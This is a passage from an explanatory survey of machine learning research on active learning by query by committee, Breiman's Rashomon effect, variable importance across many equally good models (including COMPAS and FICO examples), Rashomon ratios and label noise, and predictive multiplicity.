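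Selection also skews the labeled data toward inputs the committee disagrees on. One remedy is to request each label with a known probability and weight the labeled input by the inverse of that probability, so an input with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times.

Dasgupta and Tosh (2018), in *Structural query-by-committee*, kept the committee but penalized rules for wrong answers instead of deleting them. Each wrong answer multiplies a rule's weight by a fixed factor below 1, and the method draws committee members at random in proportion to their weights. Dasgupta and Tosh proved that, under certain conditions on the noise, this method converges on the right answer even when some of the feedback is wrong.

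Suppose the factor is one quarter, the true rule is "coins", and someone records a red coin on the left as negative. Correct labels then arrive for the three objects that differ from the yellow coin on the right in one attribute. "Coins", "coins on the right" and "yellow coins" now have one mistake each and equal weight, and the other four rules have less. Two random members still disagree about the red coin on the left 39% of the time, so the learner may well ask about it again. If the label is correct this time, "coins" has at least four times the weight of any other rule. This recovery depends on the second label being an independent attempt, because someone who misunderstands what a coin is will repeat the mistake.

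### Drawing rules at random

Query by committee needs random members of the version space, and drawing one can be harder than finding a rule that fits. It is manageable for perceptrons because the fitting weights form a convex region, one without dents or holes. A program can find one point inside and move from there in small random steps, as Seung and colleagues did. If the rules are linear and the penalty is a convex loss, the weights that Dasgupta and Tosh use also have a shape that allows efficient sampling. Efficient sampling is not guaranteed for neural networks with several layers.

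Other methods avoid sampling. Kelner (2020), in *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries*, encloses the version space of a perceptron in a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, and constructs each query to cut the simplex's longest edge in half. With *n* weights and uniform inputs, the number of labels is at most proportional to *n*(log *n* + log 1/ε) on every run, close to the known minimum of *n* log(1/ε). The method needs someone who can label constructed inputs, and Baum and Lang's experience makes it doubtful that people can do this for images.

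In fields such as fault diagnosis, a learner may know only some of the hypotheses that fit, and some of those may predict nothing about a given test. For example, a theory about why a car won't start may not predict whether the lights work, so it survives either result of that test. Rodler (2017), in *On the Discrimination Power and Effective Utilization of Active Learning Measures*, shows that some common measures of a query's value can then rank a test above another that is sure to remove more hypotheses.

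Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2019), in *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning*, used a physics calculation to find how well any such strategy can do. They considered a fixed pool of random inputs, only some of which can be labeled. Each choice of inputs to label leaves a version space of some volume, and a smaller volume means less uncertainty about the true weights. They calculated how many choices lead to each volume. Almost all choices lead to nearly the same volume, so random selection has practically no chance of doing much better. No strategy can get below the smallest volume that any choice achieves.

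Cui and colleagues found that *message passing* algorithms, which estimate the uncertainty of each missing label by repeated approximate updates, come close to that limit without drawing a committee. The result applies to random inputs and correct labels. It also relies on a simplified form of the replica method that may be slightly wrong near the extremes, where the limit lies.

### Committees of neural networks

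With neural networks, researchers usually train several networks instead of drawing at random from the version space. One method starts each network from different random weights. Another, *query by bagging*, trains each on a different random resample of the labelled data. Ofer Matan tried both kinds of variation in 1995. A later application uses a committee of reward functions instead of classifiers.

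Disagreement within a committee also indicates whether more labels would help, which a single network's confidence does not. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A well-trained model is unsure of every toss, but more tosses won't improve it. A learner that requests labels wherever one model is uncertain would waste labels on this coin. Models trained on plenty of tosses would all predict heads, so a committee would request no more labels. In their tests on labelling words by part of speech, a committee of two with no settings to adjust gave excellent results.

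Marple, Gorsich and colleagues (2020), in *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps*, used bagged networks to predict how fast a military vehicle can cross a given terrain. Each label came from a physics simulation that could take more than a week on a 20-core machine, and 200 simulations cost over $10,000. They considered only terrains on which no more than half of the networks agreed. Because the simulations ran in batches, they also chose terrains far from each other and from those already labeled, to avoid redundant simulations. The networks became more accurate than networks trained on random terrains, with less than half as many simulations. Marple and colleagues expected about 2% of the labels to be wrong, and bagging limits the damage because each wrong label is missing from some networks' training data.

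None of the guarantees from 1997 apply to trained networks, which are not random draws from the rules that fit. For example, most runs of the small training program that fits a cut-off to six cards end at one edge or the other of the fitting range, so two runs disagree about a card with 4.2 on it 49% of the time, almost as often as about the 5. Two random draws from the version space would disagree about it only 18% of the time, because nine tenths of the fitting cut-offs give it "no". A committee of training runs would therefore ask for labels on cards that split the fitting cut-offs unevenly as readily as on cards that split them evenly.

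The opposite error is harder to notice. If colour and number matched on every card in the data, and every run happened to learn a cut-off, all the networks would label a blue 9 "yes". Because they agreed, nobody would ask for the correct label.

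## Breiman's Rashomon effect and models that rely on different variables, 2001 to 2019

A committee can't detect when rules give the same output for different reasons, as the cut-off and the colour rule do on a red 9. These reasons matter to scientists, who often fit a model to learn which variables affect an outcome.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. "Data modellers" assume that the data came from a process of a known form, such as a weighted sum of variables plus noise. They estimate the weights and interpret them as facts about nature. "Algorithmic modellers" treat nature as a black box and judge a model by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too heavily on the first approach, and one of his main arguments was that many different models fit the same data equally well.

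### Three equations for one outcome

Suppose a dataset has 30 variables, and an analyst wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five. Analysts usually keep the equation with the smallest squared error, but Breiman pointed out that many others generally have errors within 1% of the smallest. He gave three equations to illustrate such a near-tie. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, so two analysts who published different equations from this set would disagree about at least four of the five important variables.

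The usual checks don't single out one model. A goodness-of-fit test accepts or rejects one model at a time, and with more than a few variables it is so weak that many models pass. Many models also perform almost equally well on held-out data. Two statisticians can therefore each have a model that passes careful checks, yet reach different conclusions about how nature works. Breiman was especially concerned about medical journals, where a few standard models had become the norm for publication, although other models that fit equally well could lead to different conclusions.

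Breiman found the same effect in other kinds of model. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three variables, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He called this *instability*. When many different models have nearly the same error, a slight change in the data is enough to change which one is chosen. Dropping the less important variables to simplify a model makes the instability worse, because the smaller models differ so little in error.

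### Averaging the competitors

Breiman suggested combining many competing models as "one possible fix". He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which each logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, used four of 15 variables. Bagging these models and combining their answers gave more stable results and better accuracy on test data than using a single model. Random forests, his own preferred method, take a vote among perhaps 100 randomised decision trees. But 100 trees are hard to follow, and he graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

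But an ensemble is itself a model, and many ensembles may also fit equally well. For the six numbered cards, a committee of two cut-offs and one colour rule labels every card correctly, and so does a committee of one cut-off and two colour rules. On a blue 9, the majority vote is "yes" in the first committee and "no" in the second. Some procedure has to set the mix of rules, and the six cards don't show which mix is right.

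D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, made a related objection by comparison with causal inference, where several contradictory models can fit the same observations and averaging them rarely gives the right answer. He and his colleagues had also tested neural networks under conditions that ordinary held-out data don't cover. Averaging the networks often helped, but where they differed a lot, the average could do worse than the best single network. D'Amour thinks the only real solution is to add information, through more precise requirements, knowledge of the subject or better data collection.

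More data of the same kind can partly reduce the disagreement between models' explanations. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tried 17 kinds of model on five public datasets and kept the three best for each dataset. They compared these models' explanations using SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the input variables. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 examples but converged as the samples grew, and bagged ensembles often agreed more. But three models are a small part of a Rashomon set, and if two variables always move together, no number of examples can show which one matters.

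### Model reliance and model class reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, looked for statements that hold for every good model in a class. They started with a measure for one model, adapted from a method that Breiman had used for random forests. *Scrambling* a variable means giving each case the value from another case chosen at random. This preserves the overall spread of values but breaks their connection with the outcome. The *model reliance* of a model *f* on the variable is

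$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the variable scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ without scrambling}}.$$

A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means the model's loss doubles without that information.

Fisher and colleagues measure the tolerance ε from the loss of a *reference model* chosen in advance, instead of from the lowest loss in the class. The reference could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict injury severity. A known reference is more practical because nobody knows which model in the class is best for the whole population. If the reference belongs to the class, its loss is at least as high as the best model's, so the resulting Rashomon set contains every model within ε of the best.

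*Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set. If the highest value is low, no good model in the class depends much on the variable, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is high, every good model depends heavily on it.

For example, suppose the class has only two rules, "yes to large numbers" and "yes to red", and each is right for 90% of cards. Half the cards are large, half are red and half are truly "yes". Scrambling the numbers turns the first rule into a guess and raises its loss from 0.1 to 0.5, so its reliance on the number is 5. The colour rule ignores the number, so its reliance on the number is 1. Model class reliance therefore runs from 1 to 5 for the number, and likewise for colour. An analyst who deleted one variable at a time and retrained would get a loss of 0.1 each time, and might wrongly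 conclude that neither variable matters.

The number and the colour also carry some of the same information. To measure what only the number provides, Fisher and colleagues suggest scrambling it among cases that match on the other variables, here cards of the same colour. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the number rule's loss then rises only to 0.244, a reliance of 2.44. If number and colour always matched, the reliance would be 1.

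Finding the lowest and highest values requires searching the whole set. Fisher and colleagues gave methods for linear models and for *kernel* models, which predict from a case's similarity to stored cases. They left neural networks as an open problem.

### A secret risk score

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company keeps its model secret, but public records from Broward County, Florida, include the scores. Fisher and colleagues trained kernel models to predict the COMPAS score for violent crime, not whether people reoffended. They used 500 of 3,373 defendants to set up the class and the reference model, and the rest to measure reliance. The tolerance was a tenth of the loss they estimated from the 500.

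| Variables scrambled together | Reliance of the reference model | Model class reliance | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the loss of any good model in the class by at most 56%, while scrambling the other three variables raises it by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one in the score, and that the other variables matter more. The two ranges do not overlap, but the wider intervals that allow for sampling error overlap slightly.

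To apply these figures to COMPAS itself, we have to assume that some good model in the class relies on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does, including through related variables missing from the records. Nobody outside the company can check this assumption. In simulations with linear models, the intervals were reliable when the true relationship was moderately curved but failed when it curved more strongly. They were about two to four times as wide as standard intervals.

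Low reliance on race wouldn't show that the score is fair, because the number of prior offences can partly stand in for race. Arrest rates differ between racial groups in ways that may not match differences in actual crime.

### Four models of the same borrowers

The credit-scoring company FICO released a dataset with 23 variables on people's credit histories for predicting loan defaults. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model on it. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for a two-layer additive risk model. The other five were between 72.0% and 73.1%, and the uncertainty for each was about two percentage points.

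Rudin and colleagues reported how much four of the seven relied on three variables: an outside estimate of the person's risk, the number of credit inquiries in the last six months, and the share of available revolving credit in use.

| Model | Accuracy | Risk estimate | Recent inquiries | Credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (a kernel model) | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
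| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The first two models rank the variables in the same order, though the second relies much more on credit in use. Logistic regression relies most on credit in use, while the additive model hardly relies on it. A bank that used its model to explain refusals could therefore give an applicant different reasons depending on the method it had chosen. Combining many trees, as boosting does, doesn't remove the problem. Each row of the table covers one type of fitted model, and the full range among good models could be wider.

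### From a range to a distribution

A range of reliance depends on the two most extreme models, and a small change in the data can add or remove them. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* with an artificial dataset of 124 examples. They drew 500 *bootstrap* samples, each made by picking 124 examples at random with replacement, and found every good decision tree for each sample. (A later section describes how programs do this.) The number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. Reliance here is the difference between the two losses, so 0 means none. For one variable, it ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first sample that good trees can ignore the variable, and from the second that they all rely on it.

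Their alternative is to average over the samples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and find its Rashomon set.
2. Calculate how much each model in the set relies on the variable.
3. For each possible value *k*, record the share of the set whose reliance is at most *k*.
4. Repeat for many samples and average the shares.

With *B* samples, and *R_b* for the Rashomon set of sample *b*, the result for variable *j* is

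$$\widehat{RID}_j(k)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f\in R_b : \phi_j(f)\le k\}|}{|R_b|},$$

where φ*ⱼ*(*f*) is the reliance of model *f* on the variable. Every sample counts equally, however many models its set contains. In simulations with a known true process, the method separated relevant from irrelevant variables perfectly, as four other methods also did. It was the only one of these whose intervals also captured the true reliance well, in 95% of the checks on new data.

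Donnelly and colleagues then searched for genes that predict how active HIV is in infected cells, using cells from two donors. On average, 78.4% of the good trees relied on the gene LINC00486, which nobody had previously linked to HIV. Yet the range of reliance included zero in 96.2% of the samples, so good trees commonly use the gene but can almost always do without it. The 78.4% is a share of trees, not the probability that the gene affects HIV, and a different class of models could give a different share.

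Drawing conclusions about the true process from these shares requires assuming that models similar to it in loss also rely on each variable to a similar degree. The two card rules violate this assumption, because they have the same loss but one relies entirely on the number and the other entirely on the colour.

Missing variables cause another problem. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) returned to the FICO data and added variables one at a time. The percentage of accounts with a balance seemed important on its own, but the interval for its importance came to include zero as they added other variables. The outside risk estimate stayed important. To allow for variables that nobody recorded, their method widens the Rashomon set. If we fix the missing variables at particular values, the true process becomes a function of the recorded ones.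 The analyst supplies an upper limit on the loss of all such functions. If these functions belong to the model class, the set of models with loss below this limit contains them all. The data can't supply the limit, so the method still needs an assumption, but it makes that assumption explicit.

An analyst may not need every good model. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the variable rankings from the best tree, the 100 best and the 10,000 best. On one dataset, the ranking from the best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from the 10,000 best, while the ranking from the 100 best had a correlation of 0.64. On 17 datasets, the correlation for the 100 best was at least 0.7.

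The same approach now works for Breiman's original problem of choosing a few variables for an equation. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a search for the 1,000 best models that use ten of 1,000 variables in an artificial dataset. Variable 599 appeared in place of variable 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests that either can stand in for the other, but an analyst who saw only the best model would not learn this.

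### Does accuracy require complexity?

Breiman also believed that accurate models usually have to be complicated, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that his own Rashomon effect undermines this belief, because if a great many models are about equally good, some of them are probably simple. She thinks Breiman missed this because his simple models were either linear or built by CART, his 1984 tree-growing program. CART chooses one split at a time without optimising the whole tree, so its mediocre predictions don't show that every small tree predicts badly.

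Bruce Hoadley, one of Breiman's critics, had evidence for this in 2001. He designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO) and reported that all his models with 27 to 36 variables did equally well on test data. His interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. The 2024 results support Hoadley, since the most accurate of the seven models was the additive one, which Rudin and colleagues count as interpretable.

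Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, where the recorded variables don't determine the outcome, as with loan defaults. She accepts that large neural networks are far better at recognising images, where the picture does determine the right answer. Breiman's own results partly fit this distinction. On diabetes data, his forest was wrong in 24.2% of cases and a single tree in 25.3%, while on letter recognition the forest reduced the error from 12.4% to 3.4%. But the forest also did much better at classifying types of glass, with 22.0% against 30.4%, although the error rates were about as high as for diabetes. Some of that gap may be due to the CART algorithm rather than to the simplicity of a single tree.

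## Why noisy data leave many good models, 2019 to 2023

Rudin's claim that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one draws on two earlier papers. In 2019, Semenova and colleagues looked for conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain simple models, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. In 2023, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* proposed that so many datasets have large Rashomon sets because chance plays a big part in their labels.

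### Estimating the Rashomon ratio

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that lies in the Rashomon set, or equivalently the probability that a model drawn at random from the class is good. We can therefore estimate it by drawing models at random and measuring the share within the tolerance. For any class, about 18,400 draws give an estimate within one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

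That precision is useless when good models are extremely rare. Semenova and colleagues wanted the ratio for decision trees of depth seven, which apply up to seven tests before reaching a *leaf*, which holds the tree's prediction. They used *importance sampling*, drawing the tests at random but giving each leaf the label that suited the training data. They then scaled the result down to account for how rarely a random tree would have those labels.

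They applied this to 38 public classification datasets, with a tolerance of five percentage points and 250,000 trees for each training and test split. The largest ratios were around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent, and the small ones were 10⁻⁴⁰ percent or less. These ratios reflect the class of trees more than the data. A tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, so random labels match a particular set of leaf labels with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ percent. The largest ratios are close to this figure, which suggests that on those datasets a sizeable share of the random sets of questions made a good tree once the leaves had suitable labels.

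Semenova and colleagues also ran five standard algorithms on each dataset, from logistic regression to random forests. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms' accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other, and the algorithms did about as well on new cases as on the training data. Where the ratio was small, the algorithms performed similarly on some datasets and differed widely on others. Similar results from different algorithms therefore suggest that the Rashomon set is large but do not prove it.

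They then repeated the estimate for every depth from one to seven. As the trees got deeper, the loss of the best tree fell at first while the ratio changed little. Beyond a certain depth, the loss hardly improved and the ratio fell sharply. All 38 datasets showed this pattern or part of it, as did 14 regression datasets with polynomials of increasing degree. Trees at the turning-point depth usually predicted new cases about as well as deeper trees, and an analyst can find that depth without held-out data. Some of the fall in the ratio is arithmetic, because each extra level doubles the number of leaves and so squares the number of ways to label them.

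### The packing argument

Suppose a simple class lies inside a complex one, as shallow trees lie inside the class of deep trees. Suppose too that we can measure the distance between two models, for example by how often their outputs differ. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ.
2. Pick as many models as possible from the Rashomon set, with any two of them more than 2δ apart. The largest possible number is the set's *packing number*, *B*.
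3. Each of these models has a simple neighbour within δ.
4. No two of them share a neighbour, because two models within δ of the same simple model are at most 2δ apart.
5. There are therefore at least *B* different simple models in or near the Rashomon set.

The argument needs a loss that changes smoothly to show that the simple models are themselves good. If moving a distance δ changes the loss by at most *K*δ, a good model's simple neighbour can be *K*δ worse, which may put it outside the tolerance. Semenova and colleagues state that the *B* simple models lie inside the Rashomon set, but they don't check this in their proof, and it can be false. Suppose each model predicts the same number for everyone, the right answer is always 4.4, the loss is the distance from it, and the simple models are the whole numbers. Every model is within 0.5 of a whole number. With a tolerance of 0.1, the good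 models are the predictions from 4.3 to 4.5, which include no whole numbers.

We can fix this by picking the models in step 2 from a stricter set, with tolerance ε − *K*δ, so that their neighbours stay within ε. The 2024 version by Rudin and colleagues has the same effect, because it counts balls of models that lie inside the Rashomon set. But this makes the first assumption hard to meet. If distance is the share of cases on which two models differ, *K* is 1 for the 0–1 loss. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the simple class must then contain a model that agrees with the complex one on at least 98% of cases.

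Rudin and colleagues think shallow trees often come close enough to deeper ones on tabular data (data in rows and columns). On the FICO credit data, they found a seven-leaf tree in about eight seconds. It was about 72% accurate, within two points of the best of their seven models. The example supports the conclusion, though it doesn't show that the assumption about distances holds.

The packing number depends on how spread out the good models are, which the Rashomon ratio doesn't measure. The ratio can be large because the set contains many near-copies of one model, in which case *B* may be 1. The ratio matters directly if the simple models are scattered at random through the complex class, a case that Semenova and colleagues also analysed but called artificial. In that case, if 1% of the complex class is good, 459 simple models include a good one with 99% probability. At the ratios they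 measured for trees, reaching the same probability would take more than 10³⁹ simple models.

### From noisy labels to a simpler class

Whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends partly on events that no record contains, such as finding a job. *Label noise* covers this kind of chance as well as plain recording errors. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy. It proposes four steps from noise to simplicity:

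1. Noise raises the variance of the loss.
2. Higher variance makes models do worse on new cases than on the training data.
3. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is near-optimal.

For a model with error rate *e*, the 0–1 loss has variance *e*(1 − *e*), which is highest when the model is right half the time. If noise flips each label with probability ρ, the error rate becomes *e* + ρ(1 − 2*e*). For example, a model with a 10% error rate has a variance of 0.09, and flipping 20% of the labels raises its error rate to 26% and its variance to 0.19. The paper proves that the variance rises for any flipping probability below one half, and extends the result to noise that depends on the input.

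The link from variance to worse generalisation is a bound. Write *R* for the models that are near-optimal on the whole population, σ² for the largest variance of the loss among them, *L* for the expected loss on new cases and *L̂* for the loss on *n* training examples. If the class is finite, then with probability at least 1 − α every model *f* in *R* satisfies

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\le \frac{2}{3n}\ln\frac{|R|}{\alpha}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{|R|}{\alpha}}.$$

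With 1,000 models in *R*, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the limit from 4.9 to 6.8 percentage points. A higher upper limit doesn't prove that the gap itself is larger, but in experiments on four datasets, adding noise did widen the gap between training and held-out accuracy for trees of a fixed depth. *Cross-validation*, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, then selected shallower trees, and boosting needed fewer trees.

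For the fourth step, the paper proves that the Rashomon ratio is lower for trees of depth *d* + 1 than for trees of depth *d* under three conditions. First, all the variables are yes-or-no, and there are fewer than 2 to the power 2ᵈ of them (16 for depth two, 256 for depth three). Second, at least *d* variables are so uninformative that no tree built only from them is near-optimal. Third, in every leaf of every near-optimal tree, correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by at least a share ε of the whole dataset.

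The paper describes the conditions on leaves and uninformative variables as typical in practice, but noise makes the condition on leaves hard to meet. In a tree that is 73% accurate, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 46% of the dataset. With a tolerance of 1%, that margin is enough for at most 46 leaves, so the condition can hold up to depth five (32 leaves) but not depth six (64). Noisier data lower the limit further. The result seems to hold beyond the cases the proof covers. In tests on 19 datasets, the ratio fell steadily as trees got deeper, up to depth seven, and as linear models used more variables.

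### More good models, or a smaller class?

Switching to a simpler class can raise the ratio while leaving fewer good models, because the total number of models falls even more. Semenova and colleagues point out that the number of good trees grows with depth, but the ratio falls because the total number of trees grows faster.

The same happens in the paper's one direct proof that noise raises the ratio. The proof covers *ridge regression*, which fits a weighted sum of the variables and penalises large weights. Random noise in the variables acts like a stronger penalty, and the class limits the size of the weights more tightly as the penalty rises. For one variable with a variance of 1, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 shrinks the range of good weights by about 4% but the range of allowed weights by 68%, so the ratio triples.

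A better test of whether noise increases the number of good models keeps the model class fixed. The paper used trees of depth four on 12 datasets and flipped up to 25% of the labels, repeating this 25 times at each noise level. It counted the near-optimal trees with a program that lists them all, which a later section describes. On average, the number of near-optimal trees rose with the noise, and so did the number of distinct *patterns*, where a pattern is the list of a tree's predictions for the cases in the dataset. Because the class did not change, noise alone must have caused the increase.

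Random label flips can enlarge the Rashomon set because they multiply the difference between any two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the probability that a label flips. Suppose the best model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 15%. After 20% of the labels flip, their error rates are 26% and 29%, so the difference falls from five points to three. If the Rashomon set includes every model within three points of the best, the other model enters the set, even if the analyst doesn't notice the noise or change the model class.

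The paper also measured *pattern diversity*, the average share of cases on which two patterns from the Rashomon set differ. If *L\** is the lowest loss in the class, diversity is at most

$$2(L^*+\epsilon)\big(1-(L^*+\epsilon)\big)+2\epsilon.$$

With a tolerance of 2%, the limit on disagreement is 17% of cases when the best model errs on 5% of them, and 45% when it errs on 27%. So accurate models can't disagree much, while noisy data allow a great deal of disagreement but don't guarantee it. The paper gives no matching lower limit. In the experiments, diversity rose with noise on most datasets but stayed about the same on two, including the FICO data, probably because those two were already noisy.

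All of these classification results use the 0–1 loss. Under losses that penalise confident mistakes very heavily, a single badly misclassified case could largely determine which models are near-optimal, however noisy the rest of the data is.

### Parameters, sample size and images

The Rashomon ratio depends on how the analyst writes the models down. For example, adding age in days to a linear model that already includes age in years changes the volume of good weights but not the possible predictions, because many pairs of weights give the same predictions. Semenova and colleagues proposed the *pattern Rashomon ratio* to avoid this. It divides the number of distinct prediction patterns that good models produce by the number that the whole class produces, so models that give the same predictions count once.

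Once a class is rich enough to produce every possible pattern on *n* cases, this ratio depends only on *n* and the tolerance, so the labels and any noise in them have no effect. With a tolerance of 5%, it is about 6 × 10⁻²³ for 100 cases and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for 200. A low value may just mean that the dataset is large or the class is rich, which makes comparisons between datasets unreliable.

More data also weaken the link between noise and the choice of simpler models. With 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, the limits on the generalisation gap in the example above fall from 4.9 and 6.8 points to 0.4 and 0.6, so an analyst would have little reason to give up a complex class. But noise shrinks the differences between models' error rates whatever the sample size. A model whose true error is within the tolerance stays within it however many cases of the same kind are added, so large noisy datasets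 should still leave many good models, even if the analyst has little reason to choose simple ones.

The evidence comes mostly from tabular data. Semenova and colleagues warned that decision trees of depth seven may be a poor substitute for the model classes that suit images, and noted that accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, kept rising as models became more complex. Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. From 2007 she worked on a very noisy one, predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s, and no complex method improved on logistic regression.

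A set can also be large for reasons other than noise. The six numbered cards have no wrong labels, yet a fifth of all cut-offs fit them perfectly. Semenova and colleagues make the same point about data in which a wide gap separates the two classes. For such data, the Rashomon ratio can stay above zero however large the model class becomes.

Recent work has mostly studied the effects of having a large Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, from 2026, finds that a diverse set gives an institution alternatives when someone learns to fool its current model, but that each additional model it releases helps an attacker reconstruct the training data. The paper also argues that near-optimal models stay near-optimal when the data shift slightly, so an institution needn't search again after every small change.

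Apicella and colleagues found that the size of a Rashomon set does not reliably show how much its models disagree. They trained pools of 100 neural networks on tabular data and images, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer networks near the best accuracy than changing the order of the data did, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases.

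## Predictive multiplicity: equally accurate models that disagree about individuals, from 2020

The size of a Rashomon set matters to a loan applicant or a prisoner only if the models in it would decide their case differently. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) used the term *predictive multiplicity* for cases where near-optimal models give conflicting predictions for the same person. They presented the paper at a machine learning conference in 2020 and urged developers to report such conflicts as routinely as test error.

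### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues proposed two measures. Both compare a *baseline*, the most accurate model in the class, with the other models in the Rashomon set. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one of those other models. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose predictions change under any single one of them.

Suppose a bank's model decides on ten applicants, and there are three rival models. The first rival reverses the decisions on applicants 1 and 2, the second reverses those on applicants 2 and 3, and the third reverses only the decision on applicant 4. Four of the ten applicants would get a different decision from at least one rival, so ambiguity is 40%. No rival reverses more than two decisions, so discrepancy is 20%.

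In the formula below, *h*₀ is the baseline, *R*(ε) is the Rashomon set, and *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the people. The bracket equals 1 if the two models disagree about a person and 0 if they agree.

$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in R(\epsilon)}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in R(\epsilon)}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum, so ambiguity can use a different competing model for each person, while discrepancy must use the same one for everyone.

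Marx and colleagues gave an example with 100 cases, which can be pictured as people with two yes-or-no traits, 25 for each combination. Those with exactly one trait reoffend and the others do not. Each rule in the class adds up weights for the traits and compares the total with a threshold. No such rule is right about all four groups, but four rules are each wrong about only one group, a different one for each rule. Any two of these four rules disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, even with a tolerance of zero, because the four rules are equally accurate and every person's prediction depends on which one is used.

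Discrepancy has an upper limit because two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. If the baseline errs on a share *e* of people, a rival errs on at most *e* + ε, so they disagree about at most 2*e* + ε. Ambiguity has no such limit, because even if every model is 99% accurate, enough rivals with different mistakes could together contradict the baseline's prediction for every person.

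### Searching for the most different rival

Marx and colleagues calculated both measures exactly for linear models using *integer programming*, which finds the best solution to a problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. For discrepancy, the program gives each person a variable that is 1 if the rival agrees with the baseline and 0 if it does not. It then looks for the weights that minimize the sum of these variables while keeping the rival's error rate within the tolerance.

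Computing ambiguity takes a separate search for each person. The program finds the most accurate linear model that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person, and counts the person as ambiguous if that model's error is within the tolerance ε. This model doesn't depend on ε, so one round of searches gives the ambiguity at every tolerance. If the solver runs out of time, it still gives upper and lower limits on the ambiguity.

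They applied the method to eight datasets on American defendants and released prisoners, after repeating some records so that half of the cases in each dataset were positive. The baselines were wrong in 31% to 38% of cases. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

On rearrest data from the COMPAS records, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%, well below its theoretical limit of 66%. The competing model that changed 17% of the predictions was wrong on 34.5% of held-out cases, only slightly more than the baseline's 33.4%. For violent crime, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people, so African Americans bore much more of the arbitrariness.

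Marx and colleagues found far less conflict with a method that takes less computation. They trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the weights, and the good models among them gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the same rearrest data. Training a batch of models can therefore reveal predictive multiplicity but can't rule it out.

Ambiguity has the opposite weakness, because it counts a person even if only one competing model in a million reverses their prediction. The 44% is therefore not the probability that a person's result would change under a randomly chosen good model.

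### Risk scores instead of yes or no

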